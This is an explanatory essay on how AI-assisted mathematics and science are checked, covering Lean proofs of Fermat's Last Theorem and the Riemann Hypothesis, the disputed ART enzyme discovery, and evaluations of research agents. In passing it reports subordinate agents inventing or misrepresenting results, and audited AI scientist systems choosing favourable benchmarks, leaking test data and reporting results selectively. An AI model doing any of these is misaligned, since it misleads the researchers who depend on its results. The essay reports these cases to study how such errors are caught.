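Buzzard thinks the agents' formalization of Wiles's proof adds nothing to mathematics. He was already 99.9 per cent sure the proof was correct, and the agents followed the published literature, mainly an account from 1995. He thinks the speed is important. If agents can formalize thousands of pages in eleven days, he expects mathematicians to start formalizing new research as they produce it. The Next Web estimates that the run would have cost about $300,000 at a comparable model's list price, though Anthropic's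 own costs were probably different.

The proof is also much less useful to other mathematicians than its size suggests. In an assessment that Anthropic published, Claude wrote that the proof isn't readable as mathematics and that the theorems named after Mazur, Ribet and others are restricted versions, proved only as far as Fermat's Last Theorem requires. About two in five of the theorem statements in the proof files repeat one in another file word for word, because each agent proved its card in isolation. The resulting proof is hard to maintain. When the team moved to a newer version of Lean, 19 per cent of the proof files needed individual repair.

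Buzzard's project is slower partly because it aims to produce general results that other people can read and reuse. He also helps maintain Mathlib, which can't accept Anthropic's code in its current form. The effort needed to write formal proofs has fallen much faster than the effort needed to read them, and Mathlib already has about 3,000 proposed changes open. The library does not accept AI reviews, and its reviewers are reluctant to read AI-generated code.

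### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

Anthropic's agents formalized one theorem whose proof experts already trusted. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on mathematical problems, many of them open, and left much of the checking to others. Published counts vary. Mehta's *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* gives 719, the number left after OpenAI withdrew three papers over the sign error described in the first section. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* counts 706 significant results.

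According to Xena, about 45 per cent of the papers came with some Lean code. None of the three withdrawn papers did. We would expect this if formalization catches sign errors, but three papers are too few to confirm it. We also can't estimate the error rate for the other papers without code unless we know how many of them somebody had read carefully.

Buzzard counted about 252 papers, roughly a third of the release, in which the code at least attempts the main result. A month after the release, nobody had systematically done the statement checks for these papers. The claims in the other two-thirds depend on readers who can follow the written argument, as in any mathematics paper, but one company released as many papers in a day as a large journal might publish in several years.

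### The Riemann Hypothesis: who did what

Mathematicians define the zeta function by extending the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … to complex numbers *s*. Its zeros, the points where it equals zero, determine how far the primes can deviate from their expected frequency. The zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on are easy to find. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all the others have real part ½.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a four-page note on his website claiming a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, which he had found with Claude and had wanted to solve since childhood. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the note's timeline, which runs from 6 October to 16 November. Mowshowitz reads the timeline as starting with an argument that OpenAI had announced. If so, the result grew partly out of a competitor's work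 within six weeks of that work's release.

*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide to the Lean code, divides the argument into one hard estimate and two more familiar steps. In outline, the proof studies a sum over the primes up to *x*, minus its expected value. If the zeta function had a zero with real part 0.6, this sum would swing by amounts that grow roughly like *x*^0.6. The hard estimate shows that over certain long ranges, which occur arbitrarily far out, a suitable combination of such sums never rises above a power of *x* with an exponent slightly greater than ½, such as *x*^0.51. When *x* is 10¹⁰⁰, that bound is 10⁵¹, but the swings would reach about 10⁶⁰. Such a zero therefore can't exist, and the same reasoning excludes any other real part above ½. Apart from the trivial zeros at the negative even integers, zeros come in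 pairs symmetric around ½, so none have a real part below ½ either.

The hard part is proving the ceiling. According to Hindustan Times, Alpöge started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a comparable result about simpler objects that behave much like whole numbers. Stepanov's technique comes from calculus and fails for whole numbers. Alpöge says he found a substitute in a chain of transformations called theta lifts, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be, which is about √*x* links for a sum up to *x*. He also says that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end, and that his description of Claude's parts comes from a machine-written summary and "might make zero sense".

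On this account, Alpöge chose the problem and the general approach, and Claude supplied at least one essential idea and most of the technical work. But there is little evidence for this beyond his word. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* points out that he hasn't disclosed his prompts or his computing budget, so it remains unclear who did what. According to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*, the note didn't say which version of Claude he used. He published the note the day after Anthropic went public, though he calls the timing horrible and denies the cynical explanation.

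Alpöge wrote in the note that a full written version came to more than 250,000 pages, and several newspapers reported this as fact. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that he apologised three days later and said he had been joking. The joke doesn't affect the Lean code, which anyone can check, but his account of the collaboration can't be checked in the same way.

### One day of checking

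Alpöge released about 17 million lines of Lean and no readable proof. Hindustan Times reported the same day that reviewers would need to check the stated theorem and look for unfinished steps and extra assumptions, which could take weeks. The review took about a day, largely because people had written the statement long before there was a proof.

In *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, Loeffler and Stoll (2025) describe how they added the theory of the zeta function to Mathlib, including a formal statement of the Riemann Hypothesis. The statement requires every complex number *s* at which the zeta function is zero to have real part ½, except for −2, −4, −6 and so on. It also excludes *s* = 1, where the zeta function has no finite value but Lean has to assign one. Loeffler and Stoll used the same theory to prove a classical theorem about primes, which would have been difficult if they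 had defined the functions wrongly.

Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, kept a public table of checks. By 22:05 UTC on the day of the announcement, it looked like this:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Compile all 175,187 modules (files of Lean code) | Passed with no errors |
| List the axioms behind the five main theorems | Only Lean's three standard axioms |
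| Compare the Mathlib files with the official copies | Identical |
| Replay every module through Lean's kernel | Passed |
| Run nanoda on the exported proof | Accepted in about 28 minutes |
| Run the latest con-leche on the exported proof | Accepted in just over three minutes |
| Run lean4lean on every module | Passed, after five modules needed a higher limit on computing steps |
| Compare the five statements with a reference file, using con-leche | All five matched |
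| Run Lean's own kernels on the exported proof | Still running |
| Run comparator from start to finish | Still running |
| Run older versions of con-leche and con-ron | Declined |

"Declined" means that a checker gave no verdict, because the older versions didn't support one kind of type definition that the proof uses. The comparison of Mathlib files addresses the risk that somebody had changed a definition in the library. Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, ran the checks with the help of Claude Code, an Anthropic product. That is less of a concern because he published the logs and the exported proof, and anyone with a big enough computer can repeat the runs.

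The following day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified both the statement and the proof, and said that all four of Buzzard's questions now had satisfactory answers. By then, dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same exported file. Lean's official kernel had accepted the proof, as had con-leche and con-ron, which the communities describe as verified checkers. The checkers worked on an export that malicious code in the original files could not affect. This was a sensible precaution because Alpöge's proof uses Lean 4.33.1, one of the versions with the display flaw that Trail of Bits found.

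Understanding AI says the proof could be wrong only if all the checkers had unnoticed bugs at once. That omits the possibility that the formal statement doesn't express the Riemann Hypothesis, although this risk is very small because the statement is short and specialists had examined it before anyone had a reason to distort it. According to Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), Sutherland also tested whether the proof yields other statements known to be equivalent to the Riemann Hypothesis, which would help expose a mistake in the definitions.

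The broader result is easier to misunderstand. Alpöge's note also claims a proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis (GRH). Sutherland specifies that "GRH" here covers only Dirichlet L-functions, which are closely related to the zeta function and track primes in regular sequences, such as the numbers that leave remainder 3 when divided by 4. Mathematicians sometimes use the same name for conjectures about much larger families of functions, and this proof doesn't settle those. The communities' joint certification names only the original hypothesis, although Sutherland's comparison covered all five theorems.

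In this case, specialists declared "full confidence" within about a day, without needing to follow the argument. In the Kepler review, by contrast, referees read for years without reaching certainty.

### Shorter proofs and first explanations

Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published two shorter versions on 25 November, again with Claude's help. One has about 300,000 lines and is meant to be readable, while the other has about 76,000, less than a sixth the size of Flyspeck. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo announced the next day that he had finished checking the compact version, and Techno-Science reports that the checking tools found no errors. Sutherland's independent checks also succeeded.

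ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* explains why the first version was so long. A volunteer project found that the final argument made up only 6.6 per cent of the code, while the rest developed the theory it needed. Deleting unused code would have cut at most about 8 per cent, and the volunteers never got the reduced version to compile. Sernau expanded the definitions into one long, flat proof, looked for simplifications across file boundaries, and then repackaged the result. Some parts needed new arguments. Lean made this much safer than editing an ordinary proof, because the team could check after each change whether the result still held.

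A shorter formal proof is still not an explanation. Claude wrote all the code and documentation in Sernau's versions. On release, Sernau stressed that no mathematician had read the whole proof and that no paper accompanied it. Rubinstein has started an exposition with help from Claude, Codex and Gemini. Its second version is 265 pages long, but some intermediate results still lack proofs that people can easily follow.

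Holtz (2026), in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, offers a much shorter route through part of the argument. MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026) says that her note is six pages long and was written with ChatGPT's help. She samples a weighted sum over primes only at the fourth powers 1, 16, 81 and so on. If the average of these samples stays below a certain bound, the Riemann Hypothesis follows, because a zero in the wrong place would push the average above it. A specialist can check this reasoning without a computer. But Holtz does not derive the bound, which is the most difficult part, so readers still depend on the Lean proof for it.

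Specialists disagree about whether Alpöge should have waited for an explanation like this. Omni's *AI-chefen*, citing *Nature*, reports that the Fields medallist James Maynard called the result a historic milestone, while Andrew Granville of the University of Montreal found the four-page note messy and thought Alpöge should have explained the proof better before releasing it. Alpöge has promised to write up the proof properly. Waiting would have given him time to learn the argument, but releasing it early let others start simplifying it within days.

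The announcement also disrupted at least one other project. Alessandro Maria Masullo had been working for months on a proof without AI. Datta (2026), in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*, reports that Alpöge's announcement led Masullo to release his manuscript while its logic still had gaps. The manuscript is about 940 pages long and, as Mowshowitz notes, far from ready by Masullo's own account, so it doesn't yet provide independent confirmation. If he can complete it, mathematicians would have a second proof, one that a person had understood from the start.

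### The Stacks Project

A library of mathematics is harder to certify than a single theorem. The Stacks Project is an open reference work on algebraic geometry, the study of shapes through the equations that define them. Johan de Jong of Columbia University started it in 2005, and many mathematicians have contributed since. In November 2026 the company Axiom Math announced that its agents had formalized the whole work. Mehta reports that the agents turned about 7,654 pages into about 16 million lines of Lean.

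Axiom gave the agents a loose hierarchy and let them find tasks they could do in parallel. The main difficulty was preserving the connections between results, since each definition has to work with all the others that use it. The company says researchers who want to formalize new work in algebraic geometry now have a foundation to build on, where they previously had very little.

These are Axiom's own claims. The statement check is also far larger than it was for Fermat or Riemann, where people could concentrate on one short theorem and ignore the agents' intermediate definitions. With a library, the definitions and intermediate theorems are the product. A theorem slightly weaker than the original would still compile, and later users might not notice until they needed the missing part. Reuse should expose some of these faults over time, because a definition that doesn't fit tends to cause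 problems in later proofs.

### The cases side by side

| Case | Who chose the problem | Who found the argument | What the checks covered | Who certified it | Who understands it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liquid Tensor Experiment | Scholze | Scholze and Clausen | The whole proof, in Lean | The human team that formalized it | The authors and the team |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | Anthropic's team, choosing a known theorem | Wiles and Taylor, building on others; agents worked out the formal details | The whole proof, with outside tools | Anthropic, with Buzzard's own checks | Number theorists, from the original papers |
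| OpenAI's manuscripts | OpenAI | OpenAI's model | Main results in Lean for roughly a third, with statement checks incomplete | No one body for the whole set | Varies by paper |
| Riemann Hypothesis | Alpöge | Alpöge and Claude, in unclear proportions | The whole proof, by several checkers, against an existing statement | The Lean and Mathlib communities | Alpöge and others, in part |
| Stacks Project | Axiom, choosing an existing text | The text's many contributors | The whole text, according to Axiom | Axiom | Its contributors and readers |

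Only two of the five cases involve new arguments by AI systems, and in both, people do not yet fully understand what has been claimed. In the other three, people understood the mathematics before anyone formalized it. The formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is therefore good evidence that agents can translate a long argument into Lean, but weak evidence about whether they can find one. With the Riemann proof, by contrast, we know that the joint system found a valid argument, but not how much of it the system could have found with a less knowledgeable person in charge.

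### The attempts that nobody publishes

All five projects worked, at least in large part. A few failures have become public, but only because something else succeeded. Anthropic reports that in August 2026 Claude was asked to prove the Riemann Hypothesis and failed, but produced a related result in the process. Claude recommended that a human number theorist check the result, Alpöge and a colleague examined it, and a formal version passed comparator. Without that result, Anthropic would have had little to publish. The failed first attempt at Fermat's Last Theorem is public because it helps to explain the second attempt.

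To estimate a success rate, we would need a list of the problems that each company tried, how long it spent on them and what the results were. Seven hundred manuscripts from 1,000 attempted problems would be a much better result than 700 from 100,000. Companies also choose which successes to announce, and we rely mainly on their accounts for how much people helped. Such work may not be confined to companies with large budgets. The Next Web reports that three researchers using personal Claude subscriptions formalized Vinogradov's three primes theorem, a classical result about sums of three primes, in three days. But we don't know how many people with the same subscriptions tried something similar and gave up.

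Forecasters had no better information. Shortly before Alpöge's announcement, some expected the Riemann Hypothesis to remain unresolved until 2035, and the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested that people and AI might prove it together by 2050. Mowshowitz reports that after the announcement, the probability on betting markets that someone would resolve P versus NP before 2028 rose from 5 per cent to more than 50. P versus NP is the question of whether every puzzle whose solution is quick to check is also quick to solve. He thinks the markets overreacted, but that 5 per cent had been too low.

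## Case reports from the experimental and computational sciences

Anyone with a large enough computer can rerun Lean's check of a proof. But Lean can't check whether a drug slows blindness, because a proof checker works from axioms, and no set of axioms determines how a human retina reacts to a drug. Lean could confirm that an average follows from a table of measurements, but not that the technician labelled the dishes correctly or that cells in a dish behave like cells in an eye.

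Researchers rely on five other checks. They can test the claim on real material in a laboratory, or on held-out data, which they set aside while developing the claim. Another team can replicate the study or reanalyse the original data, and a referee can read the paper. The entries below are typical rather than exact.

| Check | Cost | Delay | Errors it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory test | Staff, materials and equipment for every claim | Weeks to years | Effects that occur in a dish but not in a patient; flaws in the test itself |
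| Held-out dataset | Little, once someone has collected the data | Minutes to days | Biases that all the data share; answers that leaked out beforehand |
| Replication | About as much as the original study | Months to years | Mistakes in a method that both teams use |
| Reanalysis | Days or weeks of an expert's time | Weeks to months | Faults in how the first team collected the data |
| Referee | Hours of an expert's time | Weeks to months | Bugs, invented data and anything else that doesn't show in the text |

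Human research often fails these checks. Mo cites a 2015 project in which researchers repeated other people's psychology studies and got a statistically significant result for only 36 per cent of them. In a survey of about 1,500 scientists, more than 70 per cent had failed to reproduce another scientist's experiment.

### Hypotheses that people tested in the laboratory

Google announced its AI co-scientist in February 2025. A researcher types in a goal, some agents propose hypotheses, and others criticise them. The system then ranks the hypotheses by comparing them in pairs, much as chess ratings rank players by their games. Tie and colleagues classify it as a system for collaboration between people and AI. In its first tests, people set the goals, chose which suggestions to pursue and did the laboratory work.

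In one test, Google's team asked the system for existing drugs that might also treat acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. Specialists picked some of the suggestions, and several of those drugs inhibited leukaemia cells in laboratory cultures. This is good evidence that the drugs affect the cells but weak evidence that they would help patients, since many substances that kill cancer cells in a dish are useless or toxic in the body. The system's contribution is also unclear, because specialists might have found as many promising drugs without it.

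In another test, the co-scientist worked on a question that researchers had already answered in unpublished experiments. José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London had spent about a decade studying virus-like pieces of DNA that spread between species of bacteria. They found that these pieces acquire tails from different viruses, and that the tail determines which bacteria they can enter. After two days, the co-scientist ranked the same explanation first. When Penadés asked, Google told him it did not have access to his computer.

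The unpublished experiments worked like a held-out dataset, so this check was quick and cheap. But the group had published part of the answer in 2023, in a paper showing that these pieces of DNA take tails from viruses, and the co-scientist had that paper. It therefore only had to extend a published finding, which is useful but a much smaller step than the decade of work suggests.

Robin, which the non-profit laboratory FutureHouse presented in May 2025, also analysed the results of its experiments. It looked for treatments for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of sight loss in older people. Robin's agents read the literature and proposed helping certain cells at the back of the eye clear away debris. They suggested a test and a list of drugs, and people ran the test. Robin analysed the measurements, proposed a follow-up experiment to find out why one compound worked, and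 suggested more drugs. One of these, ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already prescribe for glaucoma, increased the cells' uptake of debris.

Ding and colleagues include Robin among the systems whose claims are tested physically, which they consider stronger evidence than a software-only loop can give. That seems right, because Robin's output couldn't influence how the cells responded. But the team that built Robin also ran the test, which measured cells in a dish rather than patients' vision. Showing that ripasudil protects people's sight would take a clinical trial lasting years.

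### A row of repeats in a virus

In September 2026 Anthropic announced the first result from its new biology laboratory. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) calls the discovery autonomous, with only high-level direction from the company's scientists. According to Goel's *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* (2026), the scientists told Claude to search public DNA databases for interesting uncharacterised reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. About 950 agents examined more than 200,000 of these enzymes in about 21 hours. They identified about 3,500 candidate systems and wrote detailed reports on the 20 they judged most promising.

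An AI agent reading the raw DNA of a virus that infects bacteria noticed a long row of evenly spaced repeats beside two genes, one for a reverse transcriptase and one for an unknown protein. CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool, also contains a row of repeats. The agent counted the repeats, measured the gaps between them and searched the literature for earlier descriptions. Human scientists then did the experiments, which showed that the row produces a series of distinct short RNAs. Anthropic named the system ART, for "array-associated reverse transcriptase".

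The evidence for the claims in this announcement varies greatly in strength. Anyone can confirm in minutes that the repeats exist by checking the public DNA sequence. The evidence for the short RNAs comes from Anthropic's own laboratory, in a preprint that had not been peer-reviewed. There is no evidence yet about what the system does, and Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* (2026) reported on 8 October that the company was still trying to find out.

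Public descriptions claimed more than the experiments showed. Goel's headline calls ART a gene-editing system, although nobody has shown that it edits genes. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, telling the UN Security Council that the finding was "preliminary" but might be a new gene-editing mechanism. Feng Zhang, a CRISPR pioneer, was more restrained, calling the repeats "genuinely intriguing".

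The discovery's novelty is harder to settle. Infobae's *Una IA encontró algo nuevo dentro de un virus* (2026) reports that researchers had published the genome of one such virus, MarsHill, in 2021. They had identified the enzyme and proposed an RNA that goes with it, but had not described the repeats or the partner gene. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* reports that Anthropic acknowledged the earlier work on the enzyme and claimed only the wider system as new.

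Days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his group had been studying the same enzymes for four years. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that the group had also been sharing its research with Claude. According to his account in The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, he first found the enzymes in 2022, and his group identified the associated RNAs more than a year before the announcement, using data from the same 2022 experiment that Anthropic says its AI found for itself. He also says he had uploaded drafts of his thesis and of a manuscript about the enzymes to Claude.

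In elDiarioAR's *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le robó sus ideas*, Mestre says he has no proof that Anthropic used his material. He thinks it more likely that the company's scientists already knew of the sequences and steered Claude towards them with prepared data. He also rejects the comparison with CRISPR and says the enzymes belong to a known class called retrons. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART. It also said it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team has no access to them.

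Independent discovery is a third explanation, and it seems at least as plausible as either of Mestre's. The virus's DNA had been public for five years, so two groups looking for unusual reverse transcriptases could easily have noticed the same thing. Infobae reports that in the same week a team that included Stanford researchers published similar repeats beside a different family of enzymes. Still, outsiders can't rule out the other explanations without Anthropic's training data and the full record of what its scientists gave the agents. Claude's literature search couldn't have settled whether the finding was new, because Mestre hadn't published his work.

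### What a workshop accepted

Many computational claims are never tested in a laboratory, and the usual outside check on them is peer review. Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, used peer review to test the second version of its AI Scientist, a system that generates an idea in machine learning, runs the experiments and writes the paper. With the organisers' agreement, Sakana submitted three of the system's manuscripts to a workshop at ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. The referees didn't know which papers a machine had written. One of the three scored above the acceptance threshold, and Sakana withdrew it, as agreed beforehand.

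Referees thus judged one machine-written paper good enough for a workshop. Sakana's staff had chosen the three submissions from a larger set, so the acceptance does not measure the quality of the system's typical output. Workshops are also much less selective than the conferences that host them. Sakana gave typical acceptance rates of 60 to 70 per cent for workshops and 20 to 30 per cent for main conferences, and judged that none of its three papers met the main-conference standard. At a rate of 60 per cent, the chance that a workshop would accept at least one of three ordinary papers is 94 per cent.

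Acceptance also did not show that the experiments were sound, since referees mostly judge the written paper. Mo describes an audit in which Luo and colleagues found that two open-source AI scientist systems picked favourable benchmarks, let test data leak into training, misused measures of success, and chose which results to report after seeing them. The auditors needed the code and the full run logs to detect these problems, which were easy to miss in the finished paper.

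The company Intology reported that its system Zochi had met a higher standard by having a paper accepted at ACL 2025, a major conference on language processing. But people helped prepare the manuscript, reviewed it internally and helped reply to the referees.

### Two research questions, two rejections

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) replaced anonymous referees with researchers who had already spent months on the same problem. They took the central question from each of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS 2026, another leading machine-learning conference, but had not yet made public. An agent worked on each question without seeing the paper, so it couldn't look up the answer. Those researchers then graded the result as they would a conference submission. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation.

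One question was about the "personas" that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other asked for a way to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data is facing data unlike what it was built for. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for its own model use, a further budget for experiments, and full access to the web. It could delegate work to other agents, ask for AI reviews of its drafts and monitor its spending. The graders gave these scores:

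| Criterion | Personas paper | Tables paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2, reject | 1, strong reject |
| Grader's confidence (out of 5) | 4 | 5 |

The agents handled the engineering well. They reviewed a large literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People had to fix one software bug, and they also extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing. The agents did better than expected, since nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about technical problems before the runs had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

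The agents' choice of evidence was much weaker. Both began with ideas that the human authors found sensible and similar to their own first attempts. They then abandoned the most ambitious ideas after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. The personas agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The tables agent tried and rejected six approaches within 14 hours, then wrote a paper arguing that no method of this kind could work. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called it "a huge leap" to draw this conclusion from a few failed attempts.

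More feedback didn't help, although much of it was accurate. The agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision, and it raised many of the objections that the human graders later made. The agents narrowed their claims and added caveats in response, but they didn't redesign the experiments. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient of their outside AI reviewers. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent, and both papers exceeded the conference's nine-page limit.

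Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had faked results to make a paper look better. Subordinate agents invented or misrepresented results five times, but the agent in charge caught every case. The grader of one paper was interested in its minor finding that training a model on only the style of harmful answers did not make it behave badly more generally, although training on their content can.

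A rerun of the tables question with another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in its maker's own software gave similar results. This agent did find real data that had changed over time, but it spent its $3,000 in just over two days and had little left to test its best idea. The rerun makes it less likely that one model or one piece of software caused the failure, but the evidence still covers only two research questions.

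Two questions are too few to estimate a success rate. Agents that could answer 70 per cent of such questions well would still fail on two in a row 9 per cent of the time. NeurIPS rejects roughly three-quarters of submitted papers, so two rejections alone would be weak evidence. The low scores and detailed logs are stronger evidence, because they show agents making the same errors of judgment on different problems. They support the claim that these agents could do the engineering but not the research, at least on these two questions. They don't show that agents in general can't do open-ended research.

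The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own preferred answers. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly, and that this could have affected the design. The agents had to submit something, which may have pushed one of them towards its negative paper. The team could not test Anthropic's strongest model because the company had limited the model's abilities in AI research. The team plans follow-up runs with newer models. Others can use the published reviews and logs to challenge the team's interpretation, although one set of logs stayed private along with the unpublished paper it concerned.

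This kind of check takes a lot of expertise and time. Each grader needed deep knowledge of the exact question. The research team also spent more than a hundred hours analysing the agents' logs, according to the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, which published the team's own summary.

### How often anyone outside has checked

Of the 24 working systems in the survey by Ding and colleagues, nine could run a complete research loop, in which the results of one experiment determine the next. In seven of these, the loop only reran code mechanically. In another, the developers claimed a valid check, but nobody outside had confirmed it. Only CAMEO had an externally validated check inside its loop. CAMEO is a materials-science system from 2020, before research agents used language models.

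The survey found no system based on a language model whose research loop had passed this test. However, the test is narrow because it counts only checks made while the loop was running, not laboratory experiments that people did afterwards. The survey also concentrates on computing research and coded only publicly described systems. Its two coders agreed less often about how autonomous a system was than about whether its code had been released, so the exact count could change.

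Similarly, only 38 per cent of the systems had any reported method for checking whether their results were new. The enzyme dispute suggests that even a reported method may be inadequate, since Claude did search the literature in that case.

Machines do not always judge results reliably. Ding and colleagues note that the developers of ChemCrow, a chemistry agent, found that GPT-4 could not reliably separate correct results from flawed ones when it evaluated its own work. Software can also misinterpret physical experiments. A-Lab, an automated laboratory in California, reported in 2023 that it had made dozens of new inorganic compounds. Other chemists reanalysed its X-ray measurements and argued that it had misidentified the compounds and that none of them was new. The robots had made real powders, but the claim depended on correctly identifying what was in them. The chemists did the reanalysis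 without new experiments, using published data and their knowledge of how such measurements go wrong.

### Running the same agent twice

Repeating an agent's work is harder than rerunning an ordinary program. Mo points out that a supplier can change a model without telling its users, so the same request may go to a different system a month later. Even an unchanged model usually varies its answers, because it picks each word partly at random. Small differences in the prompt can also change the result, and papers follow no settled convention for reporting prompts. To repeat a run, another team would need the exact model version, the date, the prompts and settings, and a log of what the agent did. Even then, the attempt could fail if the supplier had withdrawn the model.

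A test in Anthropic's enzyme study shows how large these effects can be. Infobae reports that the company gave seven of its models the same DNA and asked them to describe the system. When the DNA was pasted into the prompt, the four most capable models noticed the repeats in at least 90 per cent of attempts. When the DNA was in files and analysis tools were available, one model's rate fell to 32 per cent. In 39 per cent of those attempts, the model never read a stretch long enough to contain more than one repeat.

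With a success rate of 32 per cent per run, a team that reran the analysis once would probably miss the repeats, and it would need eight independent attempts to have a 95 per cent chance of finding them. A failed rerun would therefore be weak evidence against the discovery. The repeats are in the public sequence, so anyone can confirm that they exist without rerunning Claude's search. Testing a result directly is usually better than reproducing the path an agent took to it.

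This isn't possible when the claim is about the agent itself. Anthropic's statement that Claude worked autonomously and Kirgis and colleagues' finding that Opus 4.8 showed poor judgment both depend on what happened in particular runs. If the logs are missing or the model has changed, nobody can check either claim properly.

Rerunning an agent's code also repeats any bugs in it, as rerunning Flyspeck's code does. Mo cites a 2025 study in which 35 per cent of the code written by language models was less robust than human code, mostly because it lacked checks for unusual cases. In research, such code may give a wrong number without crashing.

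### How far the success in mathematics carries over

Some empirical work resembles mathematics closely enough for agents to do well. If the claim is that a program solves a problem faster, you can mostly check it by running the program. Ding and colleagues give FunSearch and AlphaEvolve as examples, since both use language models to propose programs and automatic tests to decide which to keep. Such results are about as reliable as the tests, and a long search may find a flaw in the tests instead of a good program.

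Lean also gives feedback that an agent can't argue with, whereas the agents in the shadow evaluations could respond to rejections by softening a sentence and keeping the poor experiment.

A reliable judge of empirical research could change this, and developers could use it to train better research agents, much as they can use Lean to train better provers. Kirgis and colleagues see a hint of one in the agents' own AI reviewer, which kept rejecting two papers that deserved rejection. But a reviewer that rejected everything would have done equally well. A reliable judge would also have to recognise good papers, which this experiment couldn't test.

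Laboratory work is also slow. Claude's agents took less than a day to choose 20 enzyme systems worth studying. If one laboratory team needed three months to work out what each system does (an invented figure, and probably too low), the list would keep it busy for five years. Similarly, there are far more predictions than laboratories could ever test, and finding the errors in them takes experiments. Mo cites an analysis of 74 protein structures in which AlphaFold 3, which predicts the shapes of molecules, got the overall shape right but often misplaced the smaller molecules that bind to the protein.

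Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery*, are more hopeful. They accept that physical experiments can remain the slowest step, but argue that AI can compare earlier results with new hypotheses on a scale no person could match, and so help researchers design the next experiment. If agents raised the share of true hypotheses among those tested from 10 to 20 per cent, for example, a laboratory would need half as many experiments for each real finding. The co-scientist and Robin offer some support, since people tested a few of their suggestions and found effects in cells. However, choosing which experiment to run was one of the things the agents in the shadow evaluations did worst.

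Mistakes are also likely to last longer outside mathematics. A false empirical result can get past a referee, and other papers may cite it for years before anyone repeats the experiment. Jimenez and colleagues warn that such results may also become training data for the next generation of models, which could repeat the mistake when someone asks them to check the result.

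## Controlled experiments on people and AI working together

Google's leukaemia test did not show whether specialists would have found the same drugs without the AI co-scientist. A controlled experiment can answer this kind of question by giving the same task to people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. Most experiments do not test the AI alone, and leaving it out can reverse the conclusion.

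### Two baselines

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. Most used older kinds of AI that don't generate text or images. The analysis put accuracy, error and quality on one scale using Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. People with AI scored 0.64 higher than people alone. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 74 per cent of people without it. But the combination scored 0.23 lower than the better of the person or the AI working alone.

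Both results can hold at once, as an experiment on fake hotel reviews shows. People with the AI's advice identified 69 per cent of the reviews correctly, which was better than people alone (55 per cent) but worse than the AI alone (73 per cent). In the same experiment's bird-identification task, people with advice scored 90 per cent, better than both people alone (81 per cent) and the AI alone (73 per cent).

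Vaccaro and colleagues call it "augmentation" when people and AI together do better than people alone, and "synergy" when they do better than either people or AI alone. Augmentation is the right measure for a hospital that must have a doctor make the diagnosis, because the AI alone isn't an option. A conference that can have a person, an AI system or both check its papers should measure synergy. If it looked only at augmentation, it could pay for a human check that makes the verdicts worse than the AI's alone.

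The bird and hotel results fit a wider pattern. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by an average of 0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI. This is plausible, but the experiments differed in many other ways that could also explain the pattern.

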